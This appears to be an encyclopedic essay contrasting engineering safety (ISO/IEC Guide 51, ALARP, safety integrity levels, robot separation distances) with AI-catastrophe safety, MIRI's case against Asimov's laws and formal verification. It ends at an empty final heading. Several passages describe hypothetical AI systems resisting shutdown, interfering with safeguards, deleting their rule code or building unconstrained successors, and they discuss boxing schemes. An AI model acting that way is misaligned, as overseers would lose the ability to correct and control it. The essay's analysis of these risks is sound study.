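# Safety in Engineering and Safety from AI Catastrophe: One Word, Two Meanings

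## What "safety" means in engineering, and what it came to mean for AI

In engineering, safety means freedom from intolerable risk of harm to people, property or the environment. Engineers judge it for a particular system in a particular use, such as a press in a factory, signalling on a railway line or a reactor on its site. In artificial intelligence (AI), many researchers use the word to mean preventing advanced AI from causing human extinction or a disaster on that scale, a larger and far less settled concept. The two senses now appear together in research papers and government policy, and people who use one have more than once treated the other as a confusion. The engineering sense is older and has exact definitions, sometimes with numbers.

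### Harm, hazard and risk

The definitions come from ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), a short document for people who write technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it, and they confirmed this third edition as current in July 2025. The Guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether the hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

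Water on a staircase is a hazard. The risk is the chance that somebody slips on it, combined with how bad the fall is likely to be.

So something an engineer calls safe can still hurt people. ISO/IEC note that the public tends to read "safe" as protection from all hazards. They call this a misunderstanding and advise standards writers to avoid the adjective where they can, for instance by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". The definition also involves a social judgement, because an engineer can estimate a risk, but whether it is tolerable depends on what a society will accept. This idea has been stable for decades. ISO/IEC (1990) defined safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and the 2014 edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms.

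In the procedure that accompanies the definitions, the designer first identifies who will use the product, what it is for, and how people will predictably misuse it, then lists the hazards at every stage from installation to disposal. For each hazard, the designer estimates the risk, sometimes by comparison with similar products, and reduces it until it is tolerable. The preferred remedy is to remove the hazard from the design. Guards are the second choice and instructions the last, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions.

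British law's standard for how far a risk must be reduced is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The phrase got its meaning from a 1949 case, Edwards v. National Coal Board. According to HSE (the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator), the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's guide for its own staff, sets out the court's test. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave a measure out only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them. A measure can therefore be compulsory even when its burden outweighs its benefit. Spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 is plainly not. The larger the risk, the further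 the burden must exceed the benefit before the owner can refuse.

In most cases inspectors compare what the owner does with recognised good practice, without calculating anything. They go back to first principles only for complex or new situations that good practice doesn't cover. HSE says plainly that a risk at the ALARP level is not zero. The harm will sometimes happen, and the only way to remove the risk altogether is to stop the activity.

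### Safe is not the same as reliable

A reliable system consistently does what its specification says, which is a separate matter from whether anyone gets hurt. IEC (2004), a basic guide to the subject, illustrates the difference with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, a switch cuts the motor and applies a brake. The designer's analysis might find that the brake must act before the cover has risen more than 5 mm, and that the blade must stop within one second.

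Suppose the designer writes 50 mm by mistake. The switch then works flawlessly for twenty years, always at 50 mm, and an operator can get a hand under a moving blade. That machine is reliable and unsafe. Now suppose the figure is right but a loose contact stops the motor several times a day with the cover shut. The machine is unreliable, everybody on the shop floor hates it, and nobody loses a finger. Engineers call this a "safe failure": Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*, an equipment maker's glossary, takes the term from the standard IEC 61508 and applies it to failures that trigger the protection when nothing was wrong. (The second example needs a machine that is harmless when it stops. An aircraft in flight is not, and there the two properties lie much closer together.)

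The 50 mm mistake also shows the difference between verification and validation. Verifying a system means checking that it meets its specification, while validating it means checking that the specification, and the system built to it, suit the real purpose. An engineer who lifts the faulty cover 50 mm and times the brake has verified the machine, and it passes. Finding the fault requires validation, either by putting a hand-sized probe into the gap or by asking what the 50 mm figure was for.

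Mistakes of this kind are common. HSE studied 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. IEC (2022), summarising the study, traces 44% of them (about 15) mainly to the specification, meaning that somebody had asked for the wrong thing. It traces 15% to design and implementation and another 15% to operation and maintenance. The sample was small and not random, so the exact share means little, but specification errors were the largest group.

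### Functional safety and the four levels

Protection can be passive or active. If an electric motor might overheat, a designer can wrap the windings in insulation that withstands the heat or fit a sensor that cuts the power before the motor gets too hot. Both make the motor safer, but only the sensor is an example of functional safety, which the IEC defines as the part of a machine's safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to the signals it receives. Insulation protects the motor without having to respond to anything, but the sensor must work when it is needed, so an engineer has to ask how likely it is to work.

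IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety equipment, grades protective functions in four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4, the highest. Each function, such as "stop the blade when the cover lifts", has its own level, so one machine may have several functions at different levels. The failure ranges below are from the standards, as reproduced by both itemis, a software company, and PR electronics, an instrument maker. The last column is from IEC.

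| Level | Average probability of failure on demand (function rarely needed) | Probability of dangerous failure per hour (function needed often or all the time) | Factor by which the function cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |

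A designer picks a row by calculating how often the protection may fail. Suppose a hazard would kill someone 0.02 times a year (once in 50 years) with no protection, and the tolerable rate is 0.00001 a year (once in 100,000 years). The protection must cut the rate by a factor of 0.02 ÷ 0.00001 = 2,000, so it may fail on at most 1 in 2,000 of the occasions when it is needed, or 0.05%. That is a probability of 0.0005, which falls between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the function must reach SIL 3. *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a note from the industrial controls maker Omron, gives the general rule for this probability as h / d, where h is the tolerable rate of the harm and d is the rate at which dangerous situations require the protection to act.

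Other protection can lower the SIL required. If an independent relief valve already handles nine in ten of these events, only 0.002 a year reach the electronic function, so the risk reduction factor it must supply drops to 200 and SIL 2 is enough.

Nobody can confirm the result by observation. The function in the example is needed about once in 50 years, so a single failure in 2,000 uses would take 100,000 years to appear. The figure rests on failure data for the components and on the care taken in the design. That care matters most for software, which does not wear out, because a wrong line of code fails whenever the same conditions recur. According to IEC, designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random hardware failures, and the levels were introduced because wrong specifications, software errors and human error were becoming more important. A higher SIL therefore requires more rigorous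 development as well as a lower probability of failure.

Second, the tolerable rate was an input. As Omron points out, IEC 61508 does not stipulate which safety integrity level a particular application needs, so someone has to set the tolerable rate of 0.00001 outside the standard.

### Where the thresholds came from

Much of the thinking behind such figures goes back to American nuclear engineering. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a 2025 AI Now Institute paper by Khlaaf and Myers West, starts its account with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr wanted a method for deciding how safe is safe enough. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year in a population of a million, reasoning that people normally accept risks of that size in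 everyday life. His lower design target was 10⁻⁸, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards impose on everyone. The passage quoted in the paper also gives this target as 0.1 deaths a year per million, which would be 10⁻⁷, so one of the two figures is a mistake. For comparison, HSE put a British worker's yearly chance of a fatal accident at work below 1 in 100,000, which is between Starr's limit and his target.

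Starr also distinguished individual risk, the yearly probability that a given person dies, from societal risk, the probability of a single event that kills many people. He saw that people do not simply add up harms, and may think it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to lose a day each. He argued that in a democracy the technologist's job is only to measure the risk, and others decide what to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West stress this point to criticise AI companies that set their own thresholds. The same division of labour is part of what Guide 51 means by "tolerable".

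The US Department of Defense has its own standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882, which directs engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the risk from the rest, and defines thresholds for acceptable risk. IEC 61508 goes further, using the acceptable risk to set a permitted failure rate for a particular circuit or program. Its part on software first appeared in 1998, and a second edition, IEC (2010), replaced it. A third edition is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The draft of its definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), includes terms for artificial intelligence.

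### The catastrophic sense

No document like Guide 51 defines the other meaning of "safety". *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how far usage in AI has moved from the engineers' definition. It cites the European Network for AI Safety, which describes the field as "the safeguarding of humanity from uncontrollable AI scenarios", and a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, which found that the field's practitioners were interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events. The worry is that a sufficiently capable AI system might acquire goals at odds with human values, seek power and resist attempts to shut it down, and that this could end in human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Some versions cover more than death and destruction. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote in 2020 of humanity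 becoming only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and losing the ability to create a worthwhile future.

Research in this sense of safety is mostly about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, and about supervising systems that may become more capable than their supervisors. The same system can therefore be safe in one sense and unsafe in the other. A program that occasionally miscalculates a drug dose is unsafe to an engineer but of little interest to someone who worries about extinction. That person might worry most about a system that has had no accidents and meets every applicable standard. Fearnley and Habli find that "AI safety" is also used to cover discrimination, damage to democracy and users' emotional wellbeing, and they decline to say whether this widening is progress. The widening should not surprise standards writers,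 because the *safety* entry in Electropedia, IEC's online dictionary, notes that the word's meaning may change completely in combination with others, and gives "functional safety" as one example.

### What strains the older concepts

Engineers' methods were not made for this second problem, and the first difficulty is that they depend on knowing how a product will be used. Guide 51 begins with a product's intended use and the ways people will predictably misuse it. A safety case, the structured argument that a plant or vehicle is acceptably safe, also applies only to a stated use in a stated environment. A general-purpose AI model has no such fixed use. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers seldom specify the precise application they have in mind, and they would hold an AI model in a weapon or a power station to the thresholds that already govern those systems. That remedy seems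 right for those uses, but it does less about a danger that might arise in the laboratory where the model was trained, before anyone has chosen an application.

A figure like the 0.02 in the worked example usually comes from a record of past breakdowns or from the known failure rates of parts. No AI system has ever taken control of a country, let alone ended civilisation, so there is no value for d in the rule h / d. Nuclear designers faced a similar problem because they could not wait for a run of large accidents, so they built up their estimates from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. Nobody has a comparable list of parts and failure rates for the process by which an AI system comes to have the wrong goals.

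ALARP raises a different difficulty because it accepts that harm will sometimes happen. That is sensible for mines, where people are left after an accident to change the rules, but nobody would be left to do so after extinction. Limits on individual risk are also a poor guide here. A technology with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everybody at once would give each person an annual risk of 10⁻⁴, exactly Starr's upper limit, yet its chance of causing extinction over a century would be about 1%. Societal risk, which counts events with many deaths separately, is a better measure, but its thresholds were designed for disasters that society survives.

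The last strain is that the hazard itself may react to the safeguards. A blade does not try to defeat its guard, and the SIL 3 failure figures for the switch on the cover assume this. If the fears about advanced AI are right, an AI system might look for moments when its safeguards are down, or interfere with them. The nearest equivalent in ordinary industrial practice is an intruder, and the IEC expressly leaves precautions against unauthorised people who damage the equipment outside IEC 61508.

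## Robots: machinery standards, roboethics and the campaign against Asimov's laws

A moving robot arm in a factory is an ordinary hazard, and engineers keep people away from it as they would from a blade. There is also a body of fiction about how robots ought to behave. In his 1942 story "Runaround", Isaac Asimov gave his robots three built-in laws. A robot must not injure a human being or stand by while one comes to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

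The laws had some influence on real machines. According to Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), Joseph Engelberger, a pioneer of the industrial robot, credited his interest in robots to Asimov's book *I, Robot*. But the engineers who made factory robots safe never used the laws. Two later groups took them seriously enough to reject them publicly. Specialists in the ethics of robotics objected that the laws gave machines duties that belong to their makers. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation worried about machines more intelligent than people, objected that such a machine would get round the laws.

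### Fences, distances and forces

The international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the application and the cell, meaning the robot with its tool, the workpieces and the safeguards around them. The oldest safeguard is a fence with a gate that stops the robot when opened. Fencing works well because the designer needs to know only how far the arm can reach and how quickly it stops. A fence can't protect a person who has to work beside the robot, so ISO published a technical specification for that case, ISO/TS 15066, in 2016.

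One method in it is speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure the gap between the person and the robot, and the robot must slow down or stop before the gap falls below a protective distance. The designer finds that distance by adding up everything that can close the gap before the robot is still:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the time the control system needs to react and T_s the time the robot needs to stop. B is the distance the robot covers while braking. C is the distance a part of the body can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in measuring the two positions. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the designer assumes the person is walking briskly straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second.

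In this example, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot's arm, moving at 1 metre per second, brakes steadily to a halt in another 0.3. The sensor is a scanner near the floor that detects legs, so the designer allows 0.85 metres for a person's outstretched arm. The designer also allows 0.10 metres for measurement error. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a robot arm moving at half the speed, which brakes to a halt in half the time.

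| What closes the gap | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the arm is still | 1.6 × 0.40 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.40 m |
| Arm moves before the brakes act | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Arm moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| Reach ahead of the sensor | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| Measurement error | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Protective distance | 1.84 m | 1.44 m |

So a person can come 40 cm closer to the slower arm. Of that, 24 cm comes from the person having less time to walk and 16 cm from the arm moving less.

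Another method, power and force limiting, allows contact but keeps it gentle. ISO/TS 15066 lists limits for each part of the body, based on the point where pressure begins to hurt. For steady contact, the limit is 140 newtons on the hand, roughly the weight of 14 kg, and 65 newtons on the face. It limits pressure separately, because a small force on a sharp edge can still cut.

ISO revised the standard in 2025. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, lists the main changes: the new edition absorbs the requirements for collaborative work from ISO/TS 15066, sorts robots into two classes for functional safety, and adds a test for the maximum force of Class I robots. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition. It also adds cybersecurity where it affects the robot's safety. This goes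 beyond IEC 61508, which leaves out intruders, but the adversary is still a person outside the machine.

The new edition also replaces the popular term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", as IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, points out. The change follows from the definition of safety, which engineers judge for a given use. An arm with a harmless foam gripper becomes dangerous when the gripper holds a knife. According to The Robot Report, Part 2 therefore stresses risk assessment of the application and the cell.

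These methods don't require the robot to know what a human being is or what harm means. A floor scanner, for example, reacts to a forklift just as it does to a leg. Asimov's first law would leave safety to the robot's judgement, whereas the engineers rely on geometry, timing and the people who did the calculations.

### Roboethics and the duty of humans

In January 2004, the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio brought engineers, philosophers and lawyers together in Sanremo for the first international symposium on roboethics, his name for the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. The European Robotics Research Network (EURON) then sponsored a roadmap for the subject, which Veruggio coordinated and released in 2006. Some in the field expected robots to become moral agents one day, but the roadmap left that question aside and concentrated on human conduct over roughly the next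 decade.

In 2009 Robin Murphy, a specialist in rescue robots, and David Woods, who studies how people and automation fail together, criticised Asimov's laws. Some of their objections were practical, such as that robots could not reliably recognise a human being, let alone read anyone's intentions. Their main objection was that Asimov made the robot responsible, whereas in law a robot is a product, and after an accident people look for whoever set it up badly or failed to stop it. So they rewrote the laws, and Robohub prints their version next to the principles that a British group drew up a year later.

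That group met in September 2010 at a retreat run by two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its counterpart for the arts and humanities. It posted five principles online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues published them formally in *Principles of robotics* (2017). Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, co-organised the workshop, according to Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics*. Fellow author Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, has explained that the first three principles were corrections of Asimov's laws, so all three sets can be compared side by side.

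| | Asimov | Murphy and Woods | EPSRC principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A robot must not injure people or let them come to harm | People must not deploy a robot unless the whole human–robot system meets the highest legal and professional standards | People should not design robots mainly to kill or harm, except for national security |
| Orders | A robot must obey people | A robot must respond to people as their roles require | Humans are the responsible agents and should design and run robots to comply with the law, including on privacy |
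| Self-protection | A robot must protect itself | A robot needs enough autonomy to protect itself, if it can hand over control smoothly | Robots are products, and the design process should assure their safety and security |

The other two EPSRC principles are that makers should not use a robot's apparent feelings to exploit vulnerable users, and that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The group considered treating robots like dogs and cats, which have no registered keeper in Britain, but proposed a register of keepers like the one for cars.

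The exception for national security was a compromise. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that most of those present had pacifist leanings, but armies already used robots as weapons, and the group feared it would lose influence if it opened with a rule everyone knew to be false. She later argued that armed robots should be kept out of policing because police may kill only in self-defence, and a robot has no self to defend. The group applied similar reasoning to theft and vandalism, and deleted a phrase that would have let owners build "self-defence" into a robot.

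The third principle connects roboethics to the factory standards. Boden and colleagues write that robot safety is not a new kind of problem, since household appliances and children's toys already have standards, tests and approval marks, and they want the same for robots. Bryson thinks a manufacturer should bear exactly as much responsibility for a robot as for a car or a power tool. She thinks existing law should be adequate for robots sold as ordinary products, but adds that somebody could build a robot for which the law is inadequate.

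Boddington (2016) finds a gap in this. If humans are responsible agents and robots are not, then each robot that takes over a human job replaces someone responsible with something that cannot be. For example, a care assistant who notices that a patient is distressed has a duty to act. If a robot replaces the assistant, its registered keeper can pay compensation afterwards, but there may be nobody present with that duty. Boddington accepts that robots are products and asks for more attention to how they are used in particular settings, which is close to ISO's shift in focus from the robot to the application.

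The British Standards Institution then made the principles part of BS 8611 (2016), a guide to the ethical design of robots. The standard applies the terms "hazard" and "risk" to ethics. It defines ethical harm as anything likely to damage psychological, social or environmental wellbeing, and an ethical hazard as a potential source of that harm. The designer should assess the risk and reduce it. Under these definitions, a toy robot that leads a lonely owner to believe it loves him is an ethical hazard, and the designer should list it with the other hazards.

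### Why the roboethicists left superintelligence out

The EPSRC group's reasons were partly political. Bryson writes that the funding council worried the public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and that the government wanted to counter people in the media who were promoting fear of robots. The group itself had a different concern. Its members had all seen how eagerly people identify with machines, and they feared that companies and governments would exploit this by blaming a robot for what its makers had done. Talk of robots with minds of their own makes that excuse easier, so the principles deliberately describe the present, which Bryson presents as avoiding an "extreme of futurism".

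This is a good argument about liability, but it gives no reason to think that superintelligent machines are impossible or harmless. The group's sponsor also wanted public confidence, which is a poor starting point for studying worst cases. A reader made a similar complaint in a comment on Bryson's post, hoping that a later edition would put "a visible stop marker on certain lines of development, however fanciful".

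She had written about superintelligence elsewhere on her blog. Her short list of AI's main threats, from April 2016, does not mention extinction. It consists of more power for governments and corporations, and the erosion of privacy, liberty and variety, which she thinks makes societies less robust. In a 2023 update she picked the OECD's five principles, agreed in 2019 by that group of mostly rich countries, as the best set. She regards them as essentially the British five with some improvements, such as a mention of sustainability. The main difference, she wrote, is that the OECD replaced the rule on weapons with one that makes human wellbeing the explicit purpose.

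### "3 Laws Unsafe"

The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began its campaign in 2004, the same year as the Sanremo symposium. In May, an advance notice, *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), appealed for contributors and said the campaign aimed to continue Asimov's own tradition of finding flaws in the laws. The website opened to coincide with the release of the film *I, Robot* on 16 July. Emerson (2004), in *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, promised articles, weekly polls, a blog and a reading list. Boing Boing (2004), a widely read blog, carried his announcement on the day the film came out.

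Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director, called the constraints in the film "extremely dangerous" as an approach to moral AI. He contrasted them with the Institute's plan to create a mind that was "humane in nature". His press release contains no argument for this claim, but people in the Institute's circle offered several.

*Asimov Laws* (2004), an entry on the website Accelerating Future, argues that the laws are vague and adversarial. "Harm" and "human being" seem simple because people understand them without effort, but a programmer would have to build that understanding from nothing, and the laws don't explain how. The entry also objects that the laws treat a machine as a hostile person to be coerced, when a designer could instead try to give it benevolent goals from the start.

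The rules may also conflict. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, point out that even a single rule can be impossible to follow, as when every available action, including doing nothing, will hurt somebody. They also imagine a "Golem Genie" that enforces any moral code it is given, exactly as worded, across the whole universe. Told to minimise human suffering, it would painlessly kill everyone, because without humans there is no human suffering. Similarly, in the film, a central computer concludes that it must confine people to protect them.

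The boldest claim is that a machine would work against its rules if designers added them separately from its goal. *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, a forum discussion from 2011, contains the standard reply that a machine built to maximise something will treat every restriction as an obstacle, and a superintelligent one will find ways past it that no human could have predicted. It might delete the code that holds the rules, or build a second machine without them. If designers instead make the rules themselves the goal, they return to the problem of the genie, which does what the words state rather than what anyone meant.

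The image of a literal-minded genie rested on an assumption about how programmers would specify goals, and that assumption has held up poorly. Language models learn from human writing and usually cope well with loosely worded requests. But a system that understands what people mean will not necessarily act on it, so it could still treat a rule as an obstacle. That worry depends on the system pursuing some goal persistently enough to try to get the rule out of the way. The 2004 campaign took this for granted, and it is the premise a sceptic should challenge.

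The Institute also didn't yet have a better answer. Louie Helm, by then MIRI's deputy director, told Gizmodo that no "patch" could fix the three laws, but conceded that the problem needed a lot of theoretical research before anyone could treat it as engineering. He also dismissed rule-based ethics, saying no one takes it seriously. That was unfair, since many philosophers defend rule-based theories, and his case against Asimov didn't depend on it. Asimov had insisted in 1981 that the laws were the only way for rational people to deal with robots.

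### Contact between the two camps

Both camps agreed that Asimov's laws would not work. Boden and colleagues ask how a robot could foresee every way a person might come to harm, and note that Asimov's own stories are full of loopholes, but they give more weight to the objection that the laws address robots instead of people. The Institute gave more weight to the objection that the laws would fail. It too placed the duty on human designers, since it wanted them to get a machine's goals right before switching it on, but it thought that knowing whom to blame would be useless after a catastrophe.

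Each side therefore saw little relevance in the other's work. Helm told Gizmodo that humanoid robots were largely irrelevant, because humanity would have to deal with superintelligence a decade or two later anyway. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) complain that writers on machine ethics, the study of how machines themselves should make moral choices, mostly debate which human school of ethics to install, and consider only machines of roughly human intelligence or below. On the other side, Blake, Stahl and Fairweather, in *Robot Ethics*, discuss the Institute's plan for "Friendly AI" and argue that its analysis is insufficient. They do accept that the question is legitimate and that people may eventually create beings with human-level intelligence.

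Some contact was friendlier. In a blog post on autonomous systems, Winfield quotes with approval an essay on transparency in safety-critical systems, in which Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI observes that the most powerful AI methods are often the least transparent. Winfield worries about how to certify systems that learn. An aircraft autopilot does not learn, and it is certified on the assumption that it will never change. If a system learns after certification, its certificate no longer describes it. Neural networks add another difficulty, because nobody can inspect one to find out why it made a given decision.

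A reader objected that a developer can train the network, freeze it, and then test and release the frozen version. Winfield agreed that this solves the problem of learning, but replied that the network remains opaque, and that he would be very worried by a car that braked in half the usual distance if nobody understood why. He wanted regulation and slower development, as do many people worried about extinction. Yet he found MIRI's diagnosis useful without sharing the fear behind it, writing in the same reply that he was "certainly not concerned by AI uprising". In the other direction, Boden and colleagues record that Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark cited the EPSRC principles in their 2015 research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI, which included long-term risks from highly capable systems.

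### Humanoid robots and learned controllers

Companies now use two-legged robots in warehouses and car plants, often with neural networks that turn camera images and spoken instructions into movement. Factory safety methods are harder to apply to these machines because a robot that balances on two legs falls over when its power is cut, so stopping it does not make it safe. In the worked example, the arm moved 0.15 metres while braking. If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall can topple towards the person, the designer has to use 1.7 metres instead, which increases the protective distance from 1.84 to 3.39 metres, before allowing for the time the fall takes. ISO's robotics committee has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

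The learned controller is a separate problem. Developers can freeze it, as Winfield's reader proposed, and surround it with distance and force limits that work even if nobody understands the network. These measures protect people from being struck or crushed, but they do not stop a robot from gently handing a child a cup of boiling water. Preventing that requires a system that can recognise the water and the child, and in these robots only the learned model might be able to.

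This has brought Asimov's laws back into robotics. In January 2024 Google DeepMind described AutoRT, a system in which a language model proposes tasks for a group of robots. The company gave the model a written "Robot Constitution" whose first rule comes from Asimov's first law. It also set the robots to stop when the force on their joints passed a threshold, and kept every active robot in sight of a human supervisor with an off switch. The written rules filter out bad suggestions from a model that shows no sign of trying to evade them, so AutoRT does not test the Institute's argument about a smarter machine.

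## Correct requirements and human values: MIRI and the safety-critical engineers, 2013–2015

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted work on making advanced AI safe to become a branch of engineering. He proposed "AI safety engineering" in a 2011 conference paper and developed the idea with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, which soon afterwards became MIRI. Over the next few years MIRI talked to engineers who verify software for aircraft and spacecraft. Both groups faced the problem that a system can meet every written requirement and still do something its designers never wanted, like the blade guard whose specification had 50 mm instead of 5 mm.

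### Yampolskiy's safety engineering

Yampolskiy (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, the printed version of his conference paper, rejected machines that debate right and wrong and called for machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding". Yampolskiy and Fox (2012), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, set the new field the grand challenge of finding a safety mechanism that still works after a machine has redesigned itself thousands of times without human help. They ruled out added rules and restrictions, for the same reason that the Institute had rejected Asimov's laws. The machine would need safe and stable goals from the beginning, and ideally each generation would produce a proof, which outsiders could check, that it and its next upgrade were safe.

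They acknowledged the obstacles. Errors multiply as a system grows more complex, and a single bug would invalidate the guarantee. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, may even make the proof impossible. They explained that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that it is sound, so a machine may be unable to prove that a successor is safe.

As a stopgap, Yampolskiy and Fox proposed keeping the machine in sealed hardware and letting it answer only "safe questions", which have a few fixed answers that a person could check without its help. In their example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each needing three years of work, and asks the machine which to try first. The answer is a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. A wrong answer would do no harm beyond three lost years, since the scientist devised both cures. Yampolskiy and Fox also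 wanted review boards, like those for medical experiments, with the power to restrict or ban research that might lead to general AI.

An engineer would recognise the sealed hardware as a kind of guard. But the article has no equivalent of a tolerable level of risk. It would let a machine make serious moral judgements about people only if humans were confident, "preferably with mathematical certainty", that they endorsed those judgements. HSE, by contrast, expects some harm even where an owner has done everything reasonably practicable.

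Yampolskiy described the idea differently in an interview that MIRI published. He said that safety engineering treats an AI system as a product, and that the designer's concern is whether it strictly follows its formal specification. The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, objected that this might be enough for limited systems, but that a fully autonomous general intelligence would have to have the same goals as people. Yampolskiy agreed that safety engineering would not be enough, but he didn't think shared goals were achievable either, because human values are inconsistent and keep changing, and nobody could confirm that a machine that rewrites itself would keep its original values. He thought people should not build such machines but expected them to do so anyway, and when Muehlhauser asked whether that left no winning options, he said yes.

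This is much gloomier than the article with Fox, which challenged scientists to build machines that provably keep human-friendly values.

### Muehlhauser and the verification experts

Muehlhauser also interviewed people who already proved properties of safety-critical software. Their method, formal verification, begins with a requirement written in logical notation. The engineer describes the system as a set of states and the steps between them, and a program checks whether any sequence of steps leads to a forbidden state. For the blade, the forbidden state might be that the cover is more than 5 mm open while the motor is running.

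Model checking covers every state a system can reach, whereas testing only samples its behaviour. But checking every state becomes impractical as components are added. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion combinations, and an eleventh such component makes it a hundred billion. Emil Vassev, a researcher at Lero, the Irish software engineering centre, who had worked with NASA on such methods, told Muehlhauser that model checking works well only when the number of states is small. Engineers can merge similar states to shrink the problem, but then they may prove something about a model that no longer represents the real system.

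In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, Muehlhauser described two "cultures" he had noticed among AI scientists. One builds a working system by ordinary methods and tries to make it safe near the end. The other holds that strong guarantees usually require designing for safety from the start. He placed most machine learning researchers in the first culture and people who work on safety-critical systems in the second. Vassev thought both had their place but leaned towards the second.

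The distinction mattered to MIRI because of how it expected general AI to be built. In a conversation about MIRI's strategy recorded by Open Philanthropy (2013), a charitable funder, one participant said the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms. Such a system would be very unlike one designed with safety in mind from the beginning.

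Muehlhauser's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a MIRI essay that the roboticist Alan Winfield later quoted, deals with the same worry. It sets out a common view and then lists doubts about it. On the common view, a tester who can read a program's workings learns more than one who can only feed it inputs and watch the outputs. People can read a decision tree, which sorts cases by a chain of questions, but not a neural network. This suggests putting extra money into transparent methods and into ways of making opaque ones clearer.

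He doubted the ranking. A logical system with 200 handwritten rules may be easier to understand than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but it is not clear which is easier with 100,000 of each, since a person can at least query the network for the probabilities it assigns. The AI industry has since gone the way he feared, and its strongest systems are neural networks far larger than any of that time.

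The essay also contains a warning from the AI researcher John Fox, who wrote in 1993 that a formal proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the hazards that will exist when people use the system. Johann Schumann, who worked on software verification at NASA's Ames Research Center, put the same point more concretely. His group used one large program to write aerospace code and another to prove that the code was safe. Both were too big to verify, so the group ran a small, verified checker on each proof. He compared this to factoring. It takes some work to find the prime factors of 8,051, but anyone can confirm an answer by multiplying 83 by 97. (Yampolskiy and Fox's safe questions depend on the same trick.)

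The checker cannot verify that the safety rules themselves are right. In MIRI's *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems*, Schumann says that a formula longer than five lines very likely contains a bug, and that he expects at least as many bugs in a specification as in the code. This is one engineer's experience, and he knew of no empirical comparison between formally verified software and conventionally built and tested software.

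Schumann's example of a well-studied system that still failed came from the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. Researchers had formally analysed the on-board system that warns pilots of an imminent collision, but that night the pilots received conflicting messages from it and from air traffic control, which was understaffed. He counted the pilots, the airline and the controllers as parts of the system, and thought engineers were still far from being able to verify anything like the laws of robotics.

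### "Never injure a pedestrian"

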